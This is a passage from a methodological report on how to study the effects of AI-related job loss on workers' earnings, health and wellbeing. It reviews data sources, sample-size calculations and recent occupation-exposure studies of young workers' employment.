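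Both studies also find that the largest losses come from not working. In Sweden, moves to lower-paying jobs mattered mainly in the middle of the ranking.

An AI study can measure severe losses without estimating what each displaced worker would have earned had they kept their job. As with incumbents, the researcher can compare the share of displaced workers whose earnings fell sharply with the corresponding share among comparison workers. Ordinary bad luck affects both groups, so its effect cancels out in the difference between the two shares.

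### Deaths and illness

The best-known evidence on health comes from *Job Displacement and Mortality*, in which Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) linked the Pennsylvania records used in the original earnings study to federal death records up to 2006. They followed men who had each kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979 and compared those who later left shrinking firms with similar men who had not been displaced.

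In the year after displacement, men's death rates were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. Twenty years later, they were still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. The effect was small for men displaced close to retirement age.

These percentages apply to a small risk. If 4 in 1,000 such men would normally die in a given year, a 100 percent increase means 4 more deaths per 1,000.

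Sick men may be more likely to lose or leave their jobs, which would make displacement look deadlier than it is. If a dying man stops working while his firm is shrinking, the records count him as displaced. To deal with this, Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, pooling the men who left with the men who stayed. A large firm does not cut 30 percent of its staff because one man is ill, and pooling means it no longer matters which men the managers chose to lay off. If a third of the men leave and their death rate rises by 60 percent, the death rate for the whole original workforce should rise by 20 percent, if those who stay are unaffected. The firm-level results were consistent with the main ones, which is strong evidence that selection does not explain the higher death rate among displaced men. But the pooled figure would also include any harm to men who kept their jobs and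 spent years worrying about losing them.

Lower pay may explain much of the lasting rise in mortality. Displacement cut the men's long-run earnings by 15 to 20 percent. From the correlation between earnings and death rates in the data, Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that a fall of this size could account for 50 to 75 percent of that rise. This estimate is only suggestive, because poor health can also lower earnings. The study had no data on health insurance, which many Americans lose along with their jobs.

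Sullivan and von Wachter also warn that the early 1980s were unusually bad in Pennsylvania, so the effect on a typical displaced worker may be smaller. European studies of official records have mixed results. Men in Sweden had higher death rates for up to four years after a closure, while a Finnish study found no such effect. For mental health, they cite research that found harm to men in Austria and none in Denmark. Job loss has only small effects on earnings in Austria, so the Austrian result is some evidence that losing a job can harm mental health even without a large loss of pay.

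Official health records cover nearly everyone, including people who would never answer a survey. For most outcomes other than death, however, they record treatment rather than illness. An American who loses health insurance and stops seeing a doctor will have fewer diagnoses and may look healthier, while someone with more free time may finally see a doctor about an old problem and look sicker. Emergency hospital admissions are less prone to this error than routine appointments or prescriptions, but they miss most anxiety and depression.

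### Asking people how they feel

Surveys can measure unhappiness that people never see a doctor about, usually by asking them to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The main weakness is that people stop answering, and those doing badly may be the first to stop.

Suppose 100 displaced workers all rated their lives at 7 before the layoff. A year later, 60 have new jobs and would still answer 7, while 40 are out of work and would answer 5. The true average has fallen by 0.8, to 6.2. If 90 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second respond to the follow-up, the survey records 54 sevens and 20 fives. Their average is 6.46, so the survey understates the fall by about a third.

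Linking the survey to payroll records can largely correct this. The records show who is out of work even among people who did not reply, so the researcher can count each jobless respondent twice to account for the half who did not respond. In the example, weighting employed respondents by 60/54 and jobless respondents by 2 brings the average back to 6.2. The weighting works only if jobless people who reply are, on average, as satisfied as those who do not, and the most depressed may be the least likely to reply.

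A survey also needs a baseline from before workers knew a layoff was coming. Researchers often recruit displaced workers after a layoff and ask them to recall how they felt a year earlier, but people who have just lost a job may remember it as better than it was. Studies that interview the same people every year avoid this problem, but the last interview before the layoff may take place when workers already know about it.

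### Fear of losing a job to AI

In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked US workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 percent overall, 25 percent among people who used generative AI at work and 18 percent among those who did not.

Like the earnings averages, these averages mask differences among workers. Among workers who did not use AI in their jobs, 53 percent put the chance below 5 percent, as did 40 percent of workers who used it. A minority of very worried workers pulled the averages up.

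Hartley and colleagues compare the 20 percent figure with people's fears of losing a job for any reason to show how high it is, but those fears cover one year instead of two. In a 2024 New York Fed survey, people put their chance of losing a job within a year at 13 percent on average. If that risk stayed the same for a second year, the two-year chance would be $1 - 0.87^2$, or about 24 percent. Taken literally, the two surveys imply that AI accounts for most of the risk workers think they face. More likely, people give a higher number when an interviewer names a frightening cause, or fears have grown since 2024.

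Each extra ten hours a week of using AI at work was associated with workers giving a 3.2 percentage point higher chance of losing their job, even among people in the same broad occupation and demographic group. Using AI may teach people how much of their work it can do. Employers may also push AI hardest in the jobs they plan to cut, in which case the heaviest users would be right to worry because of those plans.

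Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in layoffs in occupations more exposed to AI. Fear of AI could still do harm, since they cite earlier research in which workers who thought a layoff was likely changed their spending and job search before any layoff happened. Their own survey did not measure whether this fear makes people less happy or less healthy.

If fear does lower wellbeing, it can distort a before-and-after comparison in two ways. Suppose that without AI, everyone in a study would have rated their life at 7.5 throughout, and that the interviews give these averages.

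| | Before anyone heard of the AI project | Last interview before the layoffs | A year after the layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who are laid off | 7.5 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Comparison workers | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The laid-off workers have lost 1.2 points. A researcher who uses the last interview before the layoffs as the baseline estimates a loss of only 0.6, because much of the harm had already happened by then. Using the first interview instead raises the estimate to 0.9. The remaining 0.3 is missing because fear for their own jobs has lowered the comparison workers' scores too, and changing the baseline cannot recover it. Comparison workers whose jobs AI is unlikely to affect, such as electricians, would be less afraid, but their lives may change for other reasons.

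For this reason, a study should ask about fear directly, in both groups and from the first interview. It should also ask the same question of the same kinds of people in every wave. Until the last wave that included a question about job loss, Hartley and colleagues put it only to people who used AI at work. Anyone who pooled the waves to see whether fear was rising would be comparing AI users with the whole workforce.

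### What to measure and for how long

| Outcome | How to measure it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings (main outcome) | Annual earnings, including zeros, divided by the worker's average before the event | Each year for five years, then at ten |
| Employment | Whether the person has any earnings in the quarter | Each quarter for five years |
| Severe loss | Share earning less than half of their former pay, minus the same share of comparison workers | After one, three and five years |
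| Hours, hourly pay and employer premium | Only alongside employment, since they describe people with jobs | After one, three and five years |
| Income | Household income after taxes and benefits | Each year for five years |
| Serious illness | Emergency hospital admissions and treatment for mental illness | From two years before to five years after |
| Life satisfaction and fear of job loss | The same questions to both groups, with weights for people who stop answering | Before any announcement, at six months, then yearly |
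| Deaths | National death records | First two years, then at ten and twenty |

The researcher should name one main outcome before seeing the results. With ten independent outcomes and no true effects, the chance that at least one passes a 5 percent significance test is about 40 percent.

Five years is a sensible minimum for tracking earnings, because the Dutch automation losses were still growing in the fifth year. Ten years is better, because a shorter study can't show whether losses last that long. In Sweden, about a third of the initial loss remained after a decade.

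Mortality is a poor outcome to measure in the first AI studies because deaths are rare. Among 5,000 displaced workers with a normal annual death rate of 4 in 1,000, about 20 would die each year, give or take four or five by chance. A doubling would be noticeable, but an increase of 10 to 15 percent would add only two or three deaths, too few to distinguish from chance. Researchers can still collect the identifiers and permissions needed to link workers to death records later.

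No study of generative AI can meet this timetable yet. Someone laid off in January 2025 had been out of their old job for less than two years by December 2026. In Pennsylvania, displaced workers' earnings were still recovering at that stage, so an early estimate for AI could overstate the lasting loss.

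## Getting the data and a large enough sample

Nobody can go back and measure what thousands of displaced workers earned in each of the past five years, so a study has to rely on records that already exist. Different organisations hold different parts of them. For the insurer, the state has the claims handlers' earnings, the Census Bureau may have a survey answer about whether the company uses AI, and the software vendor has the date on which the handlers first logged in. An ideal dataset would combine:

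- each person's earnings every month or quarter, from five years before the event to at least five years after, including periods with none
- an employer identifier that stays the same through mergers and reorganisations
- the worker's occupation, and preferably their team, before the event
- hours worked
- the reason the job ended, according to both the worker and the employer
- the date each employer began using an AI system, the tasks it does and the number of staff who use it
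- links to health records and surveys

No country has all of this. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) concludes that federal sources can't yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the US labour market.

| Source | Who is in it | Delay | Main gaps | How researchers get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state wage records | Nearly all employees in one state | A few months | Occupation and hours in most states; reason for leaving; AI use | Agreement with the state agency |
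| Census Bureau's linked wage records | Employees in most of the country | 4–6 months for public tables, longer for individual records | Occupation, hours, reason for leaving, AI use | Approved project in a secure research centre |
| US tax records | Employees and many contractors | 1–2 years | Hours, most occupations, timing within the year, AI use | Approved project with a government agency |
| Displaced Worker Supplement | A sample of households, every other January | Months | Employer's identity, earnings history, AI as a reason | Free download |
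| Private payroll data | Staff of the payroll company's clients | Weeks | Jobs with non-clients; AI use | Contract with the company |
| Online career profiles | People who post their careers, mostly office workers | Weeks, but people update late | Actual pay, hours, reason for leaving, AI use | Commercial licence |
| Nordic registers | Nearly all residents | Months to two years | Usually reason for leaving; AI use | Through an approved institution, usually a domestic one |
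| Dutch registers | Nearly all residents | Months to two years | Most occupations, reason for leaving, AI use | Approved institution, for a fee |
| German social security records | Employees, but not civil servants or most self-employed people | One to two years | Exact hours, high salaries, AI use | Application to the employment agency's research centre |
| AI companies' usage logs | Users of one company's products | Weeks to months | Earnings, non-users, usually the employer | Published summaries, or a contract with the company |

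### What worker records leave out

The best starting point in the United States is the quarterly unemployment insurance reports that Jacobson and colleagues used in Pennsylvania. States send these reports to the Census Bureau, where the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics program links them into files that track workers across employers.

These files do not include occupation, so they would show that 200 people left the insurer in August 2026 but not whether those people settled claims or sold policies. Most states do not ask employers for occupation, hours or work location, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), which recommends adding all three to the quarterly reports. A few states have begun adding them. Someone would still have to translate payroll titles into standard occupation codes, which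 is hard when a "specialist II" might settle claims or repair servers. The new fields would also come too late for people who have already lost their jobs, because a study needs their occupation from before the layoff.

The Displaced Worker Supplement, the source of the official displacement figures, is part of a survey of only about 60,000 households, or roughly one in 2,200. At that rate, it would include about 1,500 of the 3.3 million long-tenured workers displaced between 2023 and 2025, even if everyone answered. If AI had displaced one in twenty of them, a researcher would have about 75 people to study. Response rates to the government's labour surveys have also fallen sharply, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026).

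Private payroll data cover many more workers than the public household survey, which Brookings notes is too small to study narrow age groups by AI exposure. Brookings also notes that records from the payroll company ADP give very specific occupations. But payroll data are poorly suited to studying displaced workers, because these workers change employers. If a payroll company handles a sixth of all jobs and displaced workers find new ones at random, five in six of those who find work will disappear from its records and look unemployed. Career profiles would show many of the new jobs but not what they pay. They also miss unemployment when people leave an old job listed for months after a layoff.

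European registers solve most of these problems. In Denmark, a personal identification number links earnings, hours, occupation and health records for almost the whole population. Dutch registers include hours but lack occupation for most workers. German records include occupation but report salaries only up to the ceiling for social security contributions, about €100,000 a year, so a programmer whose pay fell from €150,000 to €110,000 would show no loss. Results from these countries also may not carry over to the United States, where job protection is weaker and benefits are less generous.

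### Finding out who uses AI

None of these worker records shows when an employer adopted AI. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, but as Beech points out, a yes or no does not show how, or how much, a firm uses it. The insurer would answer yes whether it had automated its claims desk or bought ten chatbot subscriptions. The Bureau's Annual Business Survey is more detailed, but its questions change from one cycle to the next, which makes it hard to follow a firm over time.

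Estimates of how widespread AI is depend heavily on whom a survey asks. In a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) reports that about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while a survey of senior leaders implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had. Both could be roughly right, since large firms employ many people and may be more likely to adopt. The 78 percent figure is more worrying for researchers who need a comparison group at firms that have not yet adopted AI, because it leaves only 22 percent of workers. The Census Bureau also changed its method in late 2025, so a jump in its figures at that point may reflect the new method rather than a rise in adoption.

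Job adverts are another way to date adoption. The National Labor Exchange, a database that collects adverts from company websites and state job banks, updates every day and is open to researchers. But Beech cites an analysis in which around a fifth of online listings were for jobs the company never intended to fill.

AI companies' logs have the most detail on dates and tasks, but the companies' users differ greatly from the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 percent of US employment but 32 percent of consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and 52 percent of enterprise conversations. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 percent of employment but 0.7 percent of conversations.

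This skew can change a study's conclusion. Yin and Ogut estimated the relation between AI exposure and employment using exposure scores that differed only in the logs behind them. Scores from the earliest consumer data for Claude implied that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points. The latest consumer data implied a drop of 0.22 points, and enterprise data gave a positive estimate. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the Claude data to match the workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 93 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Reweighting data from Microsoft's Copilot, whose users look more like the workforce, shrank the estimate by 42 percent, and it remained significant. They attribute the differences between Claude's consumer and enterprise results to who the users are, though businesses may also use the product for different tasks.

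Reweighting cannot fix the biggest problem for a displaced worker study, which is that the log of a worker's AI use ends when the follow-up should begin. A claims handler who loses a job, for example, also loses access to the employer's AI account.

### Joining AI surveys to earnings records

One research team has linked a Census Bureau survey on AI use to workers' pay, although no such link is available for general use and Beech wrote in August 2026 that the bureau's AI surveys were not linked to workers' outcomes. Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Labor, Despite AI*, matched the Annual Business Survey to W-2 forms, on which US employers report each employee's pay for the year. The survey is mandatory and covered 460,000 firms in 2023. Firms also reported when they had started using AI, so the economists could identify those that adopted it in 2021 or 2022 and follow their workers'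 pay from 2015 to 2023.

Their early results concern wage growth at adopting firms, but the link may prove more valuable because other researchers could use the same method to study displacement. The linked data have several gaps. Occupations come from a separate survey and cover only about 16 percent of the W-2s. The forms do not record why a job ended, so Chequer and colleagues used very low earnings as a stand-in for layoffs. A handler laid off in August and rehired in November might appear only to have had a year of poor earnings. Most of these firms also adopted AI before ChatGPT existed. The team has linked 2024 W-2s to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which identifies firms that use chatbots, but as of July 2026 the Census Bureau had yet to release the results.

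Danish researchers have made a similar link by joining a survey of workers about their own AI use to those workers' earnings records. The survey captures use that employers may not know about, but it would miss cases where software took over part of a worker's job without the worker noticing.

### What changed in 2026

US agencies are adding AI to their statistics, but most of the additions will not help a displaced worker study much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), released in August, cover exposure to AI, not its adoption. In July, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) proposed AI questions for the American Time Use Survey, which records how people spent the previous day. The questions would run for two years from January 2027, and researchers would get anonymised individual answers, according to the notice as quoted by the DC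 Sociological Society. But each person is interviewed only once, so the survey cannot follow anyone through a job loss.

A new National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, also due to start in 2027, will interview the same people repeatedly. The Foundation for American Innovation wants it to include AI questions from the first round, because researchers can't collect baseline data later. The survey would help with studies of people starting their careers, but not of mid-career workers such as a 45-year-old claims handler.

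Several bills in Congress would go further. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would add AI questions to federal surveys and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). The bill text from Senator Hassan's office, *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, also includes reforms to give researchers more access to individual records. At a Senate hearing in July, the economist Liya Palagashvili urged the government to link firms' survey answers to data on their hiring and wages, which would turn a one-off project like that of Chequer and colleagues into a permanent resource.

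Senator Mark Kelly's *AI DATA Act* (2026) would put AI questions in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey every quarter for ten years. Researchers could then date adoption much better, provided that the wording stays the same and the survey returns to the same firms. The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) would let companies volunteer data on which tasks people use AI for, but they would have to aggregate and anonymise it first. This protects users, but researchers couldn't link the data to individual workers' earnings.

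### Confidentiality and control

The most useful records are also the easiest to trace to a person. Removing names does little to hide a 58-year-old claims handler with a heart condition who lost a job when the only insurance office in a small town closed. Statistical agencies therefore replace identity numbers with codes, keep the files on secure systems and check results before researchers can publish them. Researchers should allow months for this and expect agencies to refuse to release separate results for a small event or for a group that one employer dominates, even if those results would be the study's clearest evidence.

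Companies may also be selective in sharing data about their own effects. Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling told Axios that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were among the companies that had agreed to share data with his department, and that it would publish the findings. The agreements are memorandums of understanding, so the companies probably have a large say in what they hand over.

Outside researchers can also apply directly to some companies for data. In June, OpenAI (2026) offered selected researchers $25,000, a monthly payment for an assistant and access to usage data, but not conversations, under a non-disclosure agreement. The researchers design and analyze their studies independently, but publication goes through "the agreed OpenAI review path". A review for privacy and accuracy is reasonable, but WIRED had earlier reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had become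 more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. The company replied that it had only expanded the research team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

Blocking even a small share of results would distort the published evidence. Suppose AI lowers earnings by 2 percent, and many unbiased studies estimate this effect with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If a company blocked only the results showing a loss of more than 4 percent, about one in six, the published studies would average a loss of 1.4 percent, even if each one was accurate and well designed.

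A researcher can reduce this risk by registering the analysis plan publicly and insisting on a contract that limits the company's review to privacy and accuracy and sets a deadline for it. A better arrangement is for the AI vendor to give a statistical agency a list of its business customers and their start dates. The agency matches the list to its own earnings records, and researchers analyze the matched data inside the agency. The vendor never sees the workers' records and cannot withdraw its data after seeing the results. The list would also supply the adoption dates that earnings records lack.

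### How many workers and employers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AI layoffs cost workers more than other layoffs do, and would care about a difference of 5 percentage points of previous earnings. Individual losses vary widely, with a standard deviation of, say, 50 points. The researcher wants *power* of 80 percent, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size, at the 5 percent significance level. If all the workers were unrelated, the number needed in each group would be

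$$n = \frac{2(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\times 50^2}{5^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $\delta$ is the difference to detect and the two $z$ values come from the normal distribution.

With 50 displaced workers per employer and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' losses, the earlier adjustment for clustering multiplies that number by $1+49\times0.05=3.45$. That gives about 5,400 workers, or 108 employers, in each group. Larger layoffs help surprisingly little:

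| Displaced workers per employer | Workers needed per group | Employers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,120 | 265 |
| 50 | 5,400 | 108 |
| 500 | 40,700 | 81 |

The study needs at least 79 employers per group, no matter how many workers each employer lays off. Missing occupation data can increase the number of employers needed, as the row with eight workers shows. If only 16 percent of workers have a recorded occupation, as in the linked tax records, a layoff of 50 people leaves eight usable workers, and the researcher needs 265 employers instead of 108.

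These figures assume that the researcher knows each worker's loss. In practice, the researcher estimates it by comparing the worker with matched workers who kept their jobs, and their earnings vary too. If the standard deviation for those workers is 30 points and each displaced worker has three matches, the variance rises from 2,500 to $2{,}500+900/3=2{,}800$, so the required sample is 12 percent larger. Wrong labels increase the required sample far more. If they halve the measured difference to 2.5 points, as in the earlier example of employers' statements, the study needs four times as many people, or about 430 employers per group.

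Ordinary layoffs are easier to find than AI ones, so it makes sense to collect more of them. With four ordinary layoffs for every AI layoff, the number of AI employers needed falls from 108 to 68. Adding more ordinary layoffs lowers that number further, but never below 54.

Even 54 AI employers may be hard to find. New York's layoff notices came from 162 employers in nearly a year, and none gave AI as a reason. A researcher who finds only 30 AI employers and compares them with 30 others could reliably detect a difference in earnings losses of about 9.5 percentage points, but not one of 5. If that study found no significant difference, AI layoffs could still be reducing earnings by several percentage points more than other layoffs do.

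## Reading studies that compare occupations by AI exposure

Employers that have replaced workers with AI are hard to find, so most research so far compares occupations instead. Researchers score each occupation's exposure to AI and test whether employment has changed differently in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Such a study can cover millions of workers within months, but it only tracks how many people work in each occupation and doesn't show what happens to those who lose their jobs.

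### How researchers score an occupation

Most scores start from O*NET, a US government database that splits about a thousand occupations into tasks. In a widely used scheme by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a rater judges whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. Many studies use ratings that came from GPT-4, itself a language model. Piergiovanni Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, in *Across the Atlantic*, set out three ways to turn the ratings into numbers:

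| Could AI halve the time? | α (low) | β (middle) | γ (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes, with a chatbot alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only with extra software built on the model | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores. Suppose a claims handler has ten tasks. A chatbot could speed up four, extra software could speed up another four, and neither could speed up the last two. Then α is 0.4, β is 0.6 and γ is 0.8. These scores weight all ten tasks equally. If the two that AI can't speed up, say inspecting damage and calming angry customers, fill half the working day, a β weighted by time is about 0.38. Piergiovanni Bagnoli and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between weighted and unweighted β, so weighting matters more for particular occupations than for the overall ranking.

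These scores measure what AI could do, and people may not use it that way. *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), a report for Anthropic by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, combines the ratings with records of how people use the company's chatbot, Claude. A task counts towards the report's "observed exposure" only if a model could speed it up and people often use Claude for it at work. The task gets full weight when Claude does it outright and half weight when Claude helps a person do it. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94 percent, but Claude covered only 33 percent of tasks. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, scored zero.

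Observed exposure reflects who uses Claude, which is its weakness. Massenkoff and McCrory found that official forecasts show slower job growth in occupations with higher observed exposure, which they take as some support for the measure. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the scores to match the workforce, that association shrank by 45 percent.

### What the comparison measures

Let $L$ be employment, with subscripts for more exposed ($H$) and less exposed ($N$) occupations, before (0) and after (1) ChatGPT's release. The relative change is

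$$\text{gap} = \frac{L_{H,1}/L_{H,0}}{L_{N,1}/L_{N,0}} - 1$$

The difference in employment growth between more and less exposed occupations equals AI's effect on employment growth in the more exposed occupations if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI and AI had no effect on the less exposed group.

Massenkoff and McCrory found that workers in the quarter most exposed to AI earned 47 percent more than workers with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Outcomes for groups this different can easily diverge for reasons unrelated to AI.

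The second condition fails whenever people move between the groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 workers, and AI causes 50 workers to move from exposed occupations to less exposed ones. Employment is now 950 in the exposed group and 1,050 in the less exposed group. The exposed group's employment is 9.5 percent lower than the other group's, although only 5 percent of exposed workers moved and nobody is out of work.

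Headcounts also miss displacement when employers replace the workers they lay off with the same number of new recruits.

### The payroll evidence on young workers

The most influential study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses payroll records from ADP, whose clients employ over 26 million US workers. The sample covers only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The study sorts occupations into fifths by GPT-4's β scores and tracks employment separately by age.

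Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were then 89 in the more exposed occupations and 110 in the rest. Since

$$\frac{0.89}{1.10} = 0.81$$

young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace.

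Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. That growth offset most of the loss in the exposed occupations, where 57 percent of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample had started, so total employment for the age group fell by only 1.9 percent.

Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13 and then 16 percent, but these cannot be compared directly with the 19 percent because they came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm. By the simpler measure used for the 19 percent, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and widened by 4 points over the next eleven months. The firm-adjusted estimates still suggest a decline, but their precision varies between samples and they are sensitive to how the economists process the data.

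Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth and 6 percent in the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread displacement.

The separation rate of young workers in exposed occupations fell at least as much as that of young workers in the least exposed occupations, but a gap in hiring rates opened between the two groups after 2022. The shortfall therefore seems to consist mainly of people employers did not hire.

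The main results could, however, miss some displacement because the sample excludes firms that closed before June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, which is reassuring. But that version does not isolate closures, because a firm can also leave ADP's records by switching to another payroll company.

The gap is also much larger in ADP's data than in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the payroll data and 2 points in the survey (95% confidence interval −5.5 to +1.1). The two sources show similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes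 in the survey's population weights may explain part of the difference between the sources, but 19 percent is probably too high for the country as a whole.

The best sign that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Using Claude's records, the economists separated occupations in which people mostly hand over whole tasks from those in which they work alongside the chatbot. A one-standard-deviation increase in handing over tasks was associated with about 10 points lower employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds, and the association faded steadily with age. Working alongside the chatbot had no clear association with young people's employment. This difference is harder to explain by interest rates or remote work, although here too the measure depends on who uses Claude. The economists describe their results as "early, descriptive indicators", not estimates of AI's causal effect.

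### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a regression to compare employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms with records since 2018. They tested several rival explanations by adding characteristics of occupations to the regression.

| Adjusted for | Gap, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
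| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3, so the data are consistent with both no gap and a gap as large as the original.

The adjustment for education accounts for most of the reduction in the estimate, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it. If demand for graduates weakened for other reasons, or the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the adjustment removes a bias and the smaller estimate is better. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate with the data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce with more than 35 percent graduates. Among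 occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, which is evidence against education being the whole explanation.

Interest rates look less important, because exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive to them than others. Construction is very sensitive and has little exposure to AI. But the sensitivity scores use data from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss what happened to technology firms in 2022. *You're (not) Hired*, the Census working paper that attributes up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline to monetary policy, also found that exposed industries were not unusually sensitive to it. The paper found that higher exposure went with less hiring of young people across most sectors, which makes it less likely that technology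 firms alone explain the decline.

Timing is a more serious problem. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment insurance records to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupation and state was claiming benefits. In the most exposed occupations, that chance began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched, and levelled off afterwards. They also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that, starting with the class of 2021, graduates entered the most exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes had.

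Early 2022 was an unusually good time for exposed workers, so some of the rise in unemployment risk was probably a return to normal. Benefit records also miss many new graduates, who have not worked long enough to qualify. Still, Frank and colleagues give good reason not to assume that AI's effects began in November 2022.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that if the decline were only a return to normal, it should have stopped near the 2018–19 level. In their data, the relative position of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points above that level by mid-2020 and was back near it by November 2022. It then fell about 17 points further and was still falling long after interest rates had peaked.

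This is strong evidence against the claim that the whole decline is an after-effect of the pandemic, but it does not show that anything changed when ChatGPT launched. The relative position was falling by about 0.45 points a month before the launch and has fallen by about 0.4 points a month since. If the earlier trend had simply continued, it would account for all of the later decline. Attributing the later decline to AI therefore requires assuming that the earlier decline would have ended without it.

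### The same pattern after past recessions

Young workers fell behind in much the same way in 2001, when generative AI could not have been the cause. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, applied today's exposure scores to employer records from two earlier recessions. They compared 22- to 24-year-olds with 35- to 44-year-olds, in the most exposed fifth of industries and in all others, across 21 states. The figures are changes in log employment multiplied by 100, which are close to percentage changes when small.

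| | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Extra decline for young workers in exposed industries | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The last row is the young workers' gap between industries minus the older workers' gap. For the recent period it is (−14.3 − 8.2) − (2.3 − 6.9), or about −18. The result is almost the same in all three periods. A large decline confined to young, exposed workers is therefore not specific to AI, since young people are hurt most when employers stop hiring for any reason.

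But the United States was not in recession between 2022 and 2025. In periods outside recessions from 2004 to 2019, the same calculation nearly always gave a figure between −8 and +8. Something unusual has therefore happened to young workers in these industries. AI may be the cause, but so may something else about their broader sectors. When Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure scores among industries within the same sector, a contrast this large still appeared 12 percent of the time.

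In the same records, whether reduced hiring explains most of the decline depends on how the calculation treats short jobs. If it includes only hires who are still employed at the end of the quarter, and only separations from jobs that existed at its start, hiring accounts for −14.8 points and separations for −8.9. If it includes everyone, hiring accounts for −4.6 and separations for −19.1, because people who start and leave within the same quarter count once as a hire and once as a separation. Neither calculation is wrong, but a finding that the decline is "mainly hiring" is weaker than it sounds unless the study explains how it treats short jobs.

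Meng and Chen also checked the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. They found no clear relative decline for young workers in exposed occupations up to June 2025, but they found a decline of about 12 percent from July 2025 to September 2026. A decline this late is more consistent with improving AI than with interest rates in 2022. However, the survey could reliably detect only declines of about 11 percent or more in the earlier period, and the later decline shrank to 2 percent when they gave every combination of occupation and state equal weight.

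In Denmark, where researchers could also see which workplaces encouraged the use of AI, young workers' decline was not concentrated in those workplaces.

### Studies that find no overall decline

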